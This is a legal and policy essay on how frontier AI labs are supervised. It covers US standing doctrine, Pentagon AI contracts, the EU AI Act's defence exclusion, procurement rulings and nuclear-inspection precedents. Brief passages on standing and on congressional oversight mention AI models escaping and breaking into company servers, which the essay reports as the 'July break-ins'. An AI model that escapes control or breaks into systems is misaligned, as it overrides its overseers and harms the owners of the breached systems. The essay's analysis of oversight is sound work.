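Secrecy makes it very hard to establish standing to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and campaigners challenged a law on foreign surveillance. They often spoke to the kind of people the agencies would want to monitor, and some had spent money travelling to meet those people in person. The Supreme Court held by 5 votes to 4 that they had no standing, because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending". In *Klass*, the Strasbourg Court had treated such secrecy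 as a reason to hear the complaint.

A Californian who sued over fears about an unreleased model would almost certainly lose under *Clapper*, because the harm is hypothetical and everyone else shares the risk. If an escaped model broke into a company's servers, the company would have a real injury and could sue the lab for negligence. Suing a federal agency for failing to supervise the lab would be much harder. Courts can order an agency to act only where the law requires that specific action, and no federal statute requires an agency to supervise the lab.

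Even an agency with the power to act can usually choose not to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs in lethal injections, a use it had never approved. The agency refused. Although the prisoners' injury was clearly concrete enough for standing, the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

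Congress can change this by writing a duty into a statute. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The state was losing coastline to rising seas, and the Clean Air Act limited the reasons the agency could give for refusing. A federal law requiring inspections of frontier models might similarly let a state sue if nobody carried them out and the state could show how that failure harmed it.

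States can also let more plaintiffs sue in their own courts, because the federal rules on standing do not bind state courts. California did not do so in SB 53, which only its Attorney General can enforce. His suit against OpenAI challenges the company's conduct, not the absence of a supervisor.

Requests for information are the main exception. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask a federal agency for a document and sue if it refuses, without showing any other harm. Protect Democracy used the Act to sue over the secret terms for reviewing new models. The government can still withhold properly classified records, and judges usually give its explanations considerable weight. The Act also covers only records that an agency controls, which excludes a lab's own test logs unless an agency has already obtained them.

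## Does defence work take a lab outside civilian supervision?

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents, many of them heavily redacted, about the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The news site The Intercept obtained them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Whether such work frees a lab from civilian rules depends largely on whether the military gets the same model as everyone else.

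### Who supplies whom, and with which model

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) announced the four agreements in July 2025 and called its approach "commercial-first". Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. According to Biddle, the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including logistics, military intelligence and "warfighting".

The work has since moved onto classified networks. In 2026 the War Department announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, would supply AI for these networks. It also reported that more than 1.3 million staff had used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, in its first five months. xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on that platform on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI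 portal*).

The Pentagon is moving its classified AI work away from Anthropic because it designated the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90% of that work had moved to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake.

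| Developer | Defence work | Model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 agreement; classified networks, now being phased out | Claude Gov, a set of models only for US national security customers |
| OpenAI | 2025 agreement; classified networks; GenAI.mil | Models that OpenAI runs from the cloud with its own safeguards |
| Google | 2025 agreement; classified networks; GenAI.mil | Gemini, in a version tuned for government on GenAI.mil |
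| xAI | 2025 agreement; GenAI.mil; Palantir's Maven, a military data and intelligence system | Grok, in a version tuned for government on GenAI.mil |
| Mistral AI | Three-year framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry | Mistral's models, software and services, plus joint research |

Anthropic offers the clearest example of a separate version. Its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that refuse less often when handling classified material and understand defence documents better. The company says it gave them the same safety tests as its other models. Nothing in the announcement suggests it trained them from scratch.

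OpenAI says it does not supply a "guardrails off" model. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it says it keeps control of the safeguards, involves staff with security clearances, and does not install its models on devices in the field. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the models.

The Pentagon seems to have wanted a less restricted model. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one of the released documents requests a custom version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. Whichever account is right, the request shows that the Pentagon values a model that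 rarely refuses. Refusals are one of a model's safeguards, so a military version may be more dangerous in some respects than the public version.

The main European example is the French company Mistral, which signed a memorandum with AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's AI agency, in March 2025, according to the ministère des Armées. The ministry gave notice of a three-year framework agreement in December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. Mistral and AMIAD also do joint research on robotics and embedded systems, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

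Schwab and colleagues estimate that Mistral's models fall below California's computing threshold for frontier models. That threshold is ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so Mistral could still be subject to the Act's heavier duties.

### When a system changes use

Recital 24 of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases the exclusion partly on states' responsibility for their own security. It adds that military and defence systems are subject to public international law, which it describes as the better framework for AI used with lethal force. The international law argument is a good reason to exclude a targeting system but a poor one to exclude a chatbot that drafts memos for a supply office. The exclusion covers both if their purpose is exclusively military.

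Article 2(3) can be read in two ways. "Exclusively" suggests that a single civilian customer brings the whole system under the Act, while "in so far" suggests that the Act covers only the system's civilian uses.

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act treats a system's supplier separately from its user. The supplier of a system meant for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, even though an army's own use of it is exempt. If a supplier markets a system only to civilians and an army then adopts it, with or without changes, the army's use is outside the Act but the supplier's civilian duties continue.

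Recital 24, as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, is also the source of the Commission's rule that a military system must comply with the Act even during temporary civilian use. Complying may be difficult. Suppose an army lends a planning tool to a city after a flood, and the city uses it to decide which emergency calls get help first. The Act lists that use as high-risk, so the tool will need technical documentation and risk management once the duties for such uses begin. A supplier that expected only military customers may have prepared neither, and the city cannot reconstruct how a lab trained its model.

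Military and civilian uses can easily mix under the French agreement. It is open to the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, the national aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). The last three also do civilian work. The hydrographic service, for example, makes charts that merchant ships use. If it used one Mistral tool for both naval operations and public charts, the tool would no longer be exclusively military.

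Anthropic said in 2025 that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States would give more than 10,000 staff access to Claude for work on nuclear deterrence, energy security and materials science. The AI Act does not apply to that arrangement, but a European laboratory with the same mix of work could not treat the whole arrangement as defence.

Vogiatzoglou doubted on Verfassungsblog that companies would find it profitable to build systems solely for national security to avoid the Act. She is probably right that avoidance would not be reason enough. But a lab may still build a separate version because its customer wants one, as happened with Claude Gov. In Europe, such a version would fall outside the Act even if the lab had not built it for that purpose.

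### Does a defence contract end the duties for the model?

Suppose Mistral builds a planning tool for the French army on a general-purpose model that it also sells to banks. Article 2(3) excludes the tool if the army uses it only for military purposes. But unlike the two research exclusions, Article 2(3) does not mention models, so on a plain reading Mistral keeps all its duties for the model.

The drafting history supports that reading. In the Council's draft of December 2022, the research exclusions, like the defence exclusion, named only systems. The final Act added models to both research exclusions and left the defence exclusion as it was. The negotiators evidently went through Article 2 with models in mind, though an oversight is possible because they settled the rules on general-purpose models late and quickly.

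The French government could reply by citing an earlier sentence in the same paragraph of *Article 2*, under which nothing in the Act affects member states' powers over national security. That sentence is not limited to systems, so it also applies to the duties for models. If the Commission asked Mistral to withdraw a model that French intelligence relied on, France would say the Commission was interfering with its security.

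France would have a reasonable objection to an order withdrawing a model its army uses, but a much weaker objection to testing and reporting duties. The EU Court has held that a security purpose does not by itself exempt a company from EU rules on another subject. Requiring Mistral to check whether a model sold to banks could help build a weapon would not stop the army from using that model. Mistral would not have to tell the AI Office what the army does with the model, and the Act requires authorities to protect information that bears on national security. Even a withdrawal order could exempt the army's copy.

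A second reply relies on Recital 97, which brings a model under the Act through the system it is built into. If the only such system is military, and therefore excluded, the recital may not apply. This argument could help a lab that built a model only for an army, but not one whose model is already on sale to civilians.

No court has ruled on any of this. In *Automating Authority*, a critical study of AI in policing and border control, the civil liberties group Statewatch predicts substantial litigation over the Act and lists the scope of the national security exemption among the points that conflict with existing law.

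### Helicopters and a turntable

In public purchasing, the EU Court has more experience with products that have both military and civilian uses. Governments must normally invite competing bids for large contracts. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state depart from this rule for measures connected with arms, munitions and war material, where it considers them necessary to protect its essential security interests. These measures must not distort competition in products that are "not intended for specifically military purposes".

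For years, Italy bought helicopters directly from the manufacturer Agusta, without competition, for services including its fire brigade, police forces, coastguard and forestry service. It argued that the helicopters were dual-use and might serve military purposes. In *Commission v Italy* (2008), the Court rejected this argument. Italy had to follow the ordinary procurement rules because the helicopters were certain to have civilian uses and military use was only a possibility. Italy also said it needed confidentiality, but the Court found that it had not shown why a competitive procedure could not protect secrets.

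*InsTiimi* (2012) was a harder case because the buyer was military. The Finnish Defence Forces bought a turntable, which turns and tilts objects during electromagnetic measurements, to simulate combat situations. A company complained that the purchase had not followed EU tender rules. The Court held that a military buyer with a military purpose is not enough to avoid those rules if the product has largely identical civilian applications. The product itself must be specially designed and developed for military purposes, which can include substantial modification of a civilian product. Even then, the state must show that it needs to set the rules aside to protect its essential security interests. The Court left the Finnish judges to decide whether the turntable qualified.

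France may soon test how far these rulings apply to AI. On 19 June 2026 its armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest" so that the ministry could use exceptional purchasing procedures, which she said could shorten purchases from months to weeks (ministère des Armées, *Intelligence artificielle*, 2026). The statement does not mention Article 346, but its wording is close to the article's, and the ministry says EU law provides for such procedures.

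The ministry defines defence AI as AI built into systems for using or suppressing force. A drone's targeting software would fit that definition and probably satisfy *InsTiimi* too. An ordinary language model that summarises reports would satisfy neither, even if a general uses it. Vautrin also mentioned intelligence and cybersecurity, where banks and armies often use the same commercial tools.

The declaration changes how the ministry buys AI but does not affect anyone's duties under the AI Act. It could still make supervision harder, because exceptional procedures may remove the public tender, one of the few ways a regulator or journalist learns that a ministry is buying a system.

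### Three kinds of military model

The purchasing cases do not apply directly to the AI Act. The exclusion in Article 2(3) covers systems used "with or without modification", so an unmodified commercial system can qualify, which *InsTiimi* would not allow under the purchasing rules. But the rulings suggest how the Court might approach a lab that says its model is military.

**A general model sold to a ministry** resembles the Italian helicopters, because civilian use is certain. The ministry's own system can be outside the Act if its purpose is exclusively military, but the lab keeps its duties for the model. The defence contract changes almost nothing for the AI Office, which can test the civilian copy without learning anything about the military use.

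A lab may fine-tune a model for a ministry, which means training it further on selected material, for example to reduce refusals. Under *InsTiimi*, enough fine-tuning might turn a civilian product into a military one. But the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models count everything from one pre-training run as a single model, which suggests that a version a lab adapts from its own model is still part of that model. A court could accept both views, because a government may need to buy a special version without a tender and the lab may still have to consider that version when it assesses the risks of the model as a whole.

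The lab would object that this forces it to describe a secret product to Brussels. A sensible compromise would let it report how the version's abilities and safeguards differ from the public one, without disclosing the customer's data or purposes. If a defence contractor does the fine-tuning instead, under the guidelines the contractor generally counts as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and few adaptations come close to that.

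A model could be trained from scratch for a single military customer. Selling it to a European defence ministry would place it on the EU market, and because the exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only systems, not models, a plain reading would let the AI Office inspect a purely military model. A court would probably avoid this strange result by relying on the sentence that protects states' powers over national security. This is the only case in which defence work is likely to take a frontier model entirely outside the Act.

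It is also the most expensive case, since a second large training run might cost a lab as much as the first. None of the agreements described above is known to involve a second run. Governments with enough computing power could also train a model themselves, in which case no company would have placed it on the market.

The exclusion matters less for American labs, because a version supplied only to the Pentagon in the United States is not on the EU market anyway. The AI Office could ask about it only as a variant of a model the lab also sells in Europe.

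### Nuclear material for submarines

Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for a military exemption that does not leave the inspectors entirely in the dark. Countries that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The treaty does not ban nuclear-powered submarines, whose fuel an inspector cannot easily visit at sea. Paragraph 14 of the agency's standard inspection agreement therefore allows a state to withdraw material from inspection for a military use that the treaty permits. It works as follows:

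1. The state informs the agency and makes clear that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons, and that the military use breaks no promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes.
2. The state and the agency agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when or in what circumstances inspections will stop.
3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material.
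4. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The agency's consent covers timing, procedures and reporting. It may not demand classified knowledge of the military activity or decide whether to approve it.

No state had completed such an arrangement by late 2025. Brazil, which is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, asked in 2022 to begin talks under a similar clause in its own inspection agreement. Australia asked in March 2023, after agreeing to acquire submarines with help from the United States and Britain.

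Australia and Brazil present different problems for inspectors. Australia expects to receive sealed reactors with fuel that lasts the life of the submarine, and has said it will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. But the fuel is highly enriched, so it could be used in a weapon if diverted. Brazil plans to use less enriched uranium but makes its own fuel, so inspectors have to follow material through more stages. China has objected to the Australian plan and disputes whether paragraph 14 covers it. The first arrangement will set an example for later ones, so it may be better to negotiate slowly than to agree to lenient terms.

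The AI Act has nothing like the first or third step, so nobody has to keep a list of the military versions of a model. An equivalent rule could require a lab to tell a cleared official that a military version exists, which model it comes from and how much computing power went into it. The lab would report again if the version returned to civilian use, and neither report would reveal a military operation.

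Inspectors could not find an undeclared military copy of a model by counting, because a lab can copy the weights in minutes and still have the original. A kilogram of uranium in a submarine, by contrast, is missing from the civilian stock, so inspectors can compare totals. But copying also makes inspection less intrusive. An inspector can study a civilian copy of a model while the army uses another, but would have to board a submarine to examine its fuel.

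### Who supervises instead

Military AI outside civilian law still has overseers. Defence ministries have their own rules, inspectors general audit the ministries, and legislatures control their budgets. The table applies the four tests of supervision to each overseer, using the United States as the example.

| Overseer | Does the lab have a legal duty? | Must it tell anyone outside? | May an outside body inspect? | Can anyone punish a breach? |
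|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Department | Yes, under its contract | Yes, the department, as far as the contract provides | The department can test what it buys | It can end the contract or seek damages |
| Inspector general | No new safety duty | When asked for records | Yes, including contractors' records | No, but it can refer cases to prosecutors |
| Congress | Only if it passes a law | When it demands testimony or documents | It can investigate and issue subpoenas | Mainly by changing the law or the budget |

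A defence ministry can learn a great deal about a lab's models by being a large customer. The Intercept reports that the 2025 contracts scheduled "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the labs would predict the dangers of their coming models. This is more than any American law requires a lab to tell the federal government about unreleased models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, doubts that labs are good at such forecasts and points to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The July break-ins suggest that labs do not always foresee what their models will do.

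A defence department can be a demanding customer without protecting anyone else. It has good reason to test whether a model is reliable, secure and useful, but less reason to ask how the lab uses its next model in-house. It may also want fewer safeguards, as the request for "minimal refusal rates" suggests.

The Pentagon's best-known rule on the subject is Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons. It requires rigorous testing, and senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need. The directive binds the department, but the department can rewrite it. It covers weapons rather than AI models in general.

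OpenAI's contract repeats part of the directive and bars the use of its models to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract fixes the current standards even if the government later changes them. The published extract only partly supports this, because it dates the directive but not the "Department policy". Either way, these terms let OpenAI restrict what its military customer does with its models, but they don't give anyone a right to supervise OpenAI.

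The laws of war bind every army, and many states must review new weapons for legality. These rules cover whether a weapon can be used lawfully, but provide few technical standards for a model whose behaviour may change in unfamiliar conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) overstates the legal gap when it says that no binding standards govern how militaries design, validate or deploy military AI systems. The paper proposes stricter oversight wherever AI contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if a person makes the final choice.

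The Pentagon's inspector general is the closest American equivalent to an independent inspector with a security clearance. The office can examine secret programmes, subpoena contractors' records and report to Congress. But it mainly looks for waste, fraud and broken rules, so it needs a rule to check against. The defence secretary can stop an investigation on national security grounds, although Congress must then be told. The president can remove the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025.

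How much defence officials say about testing is partly their choice. Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told DefenseScoop that he used to discuss testing with reporters without revealing anything sensitive. He thought officials should have said more plainly that they would work with the four labs to understand how the labs test their models.

Members of Congress can question officials in secret, withhold funding and write new duties into law. So far they have mostly complained. Tucker reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) that lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy in August while officials and companies worked out safety measures in secret. Senator Warren's office has published letters about the designation of Anthropic, but a letter from one senator does not oblige anyone to hand over a model or its test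 results.

French deputies Chatelain, Girard and colleagues also proposed, in *Amendement N°657*, adding three paragraphs on military uses of AI to the report attached to a defence bill, but the National Assembly rejected them. A parliament could instead give a small, security-cleared committee the right to see a list of military models and any serious incidents involving them. Parliaments in several countries already oversee intelligence agencies in roughly this way.
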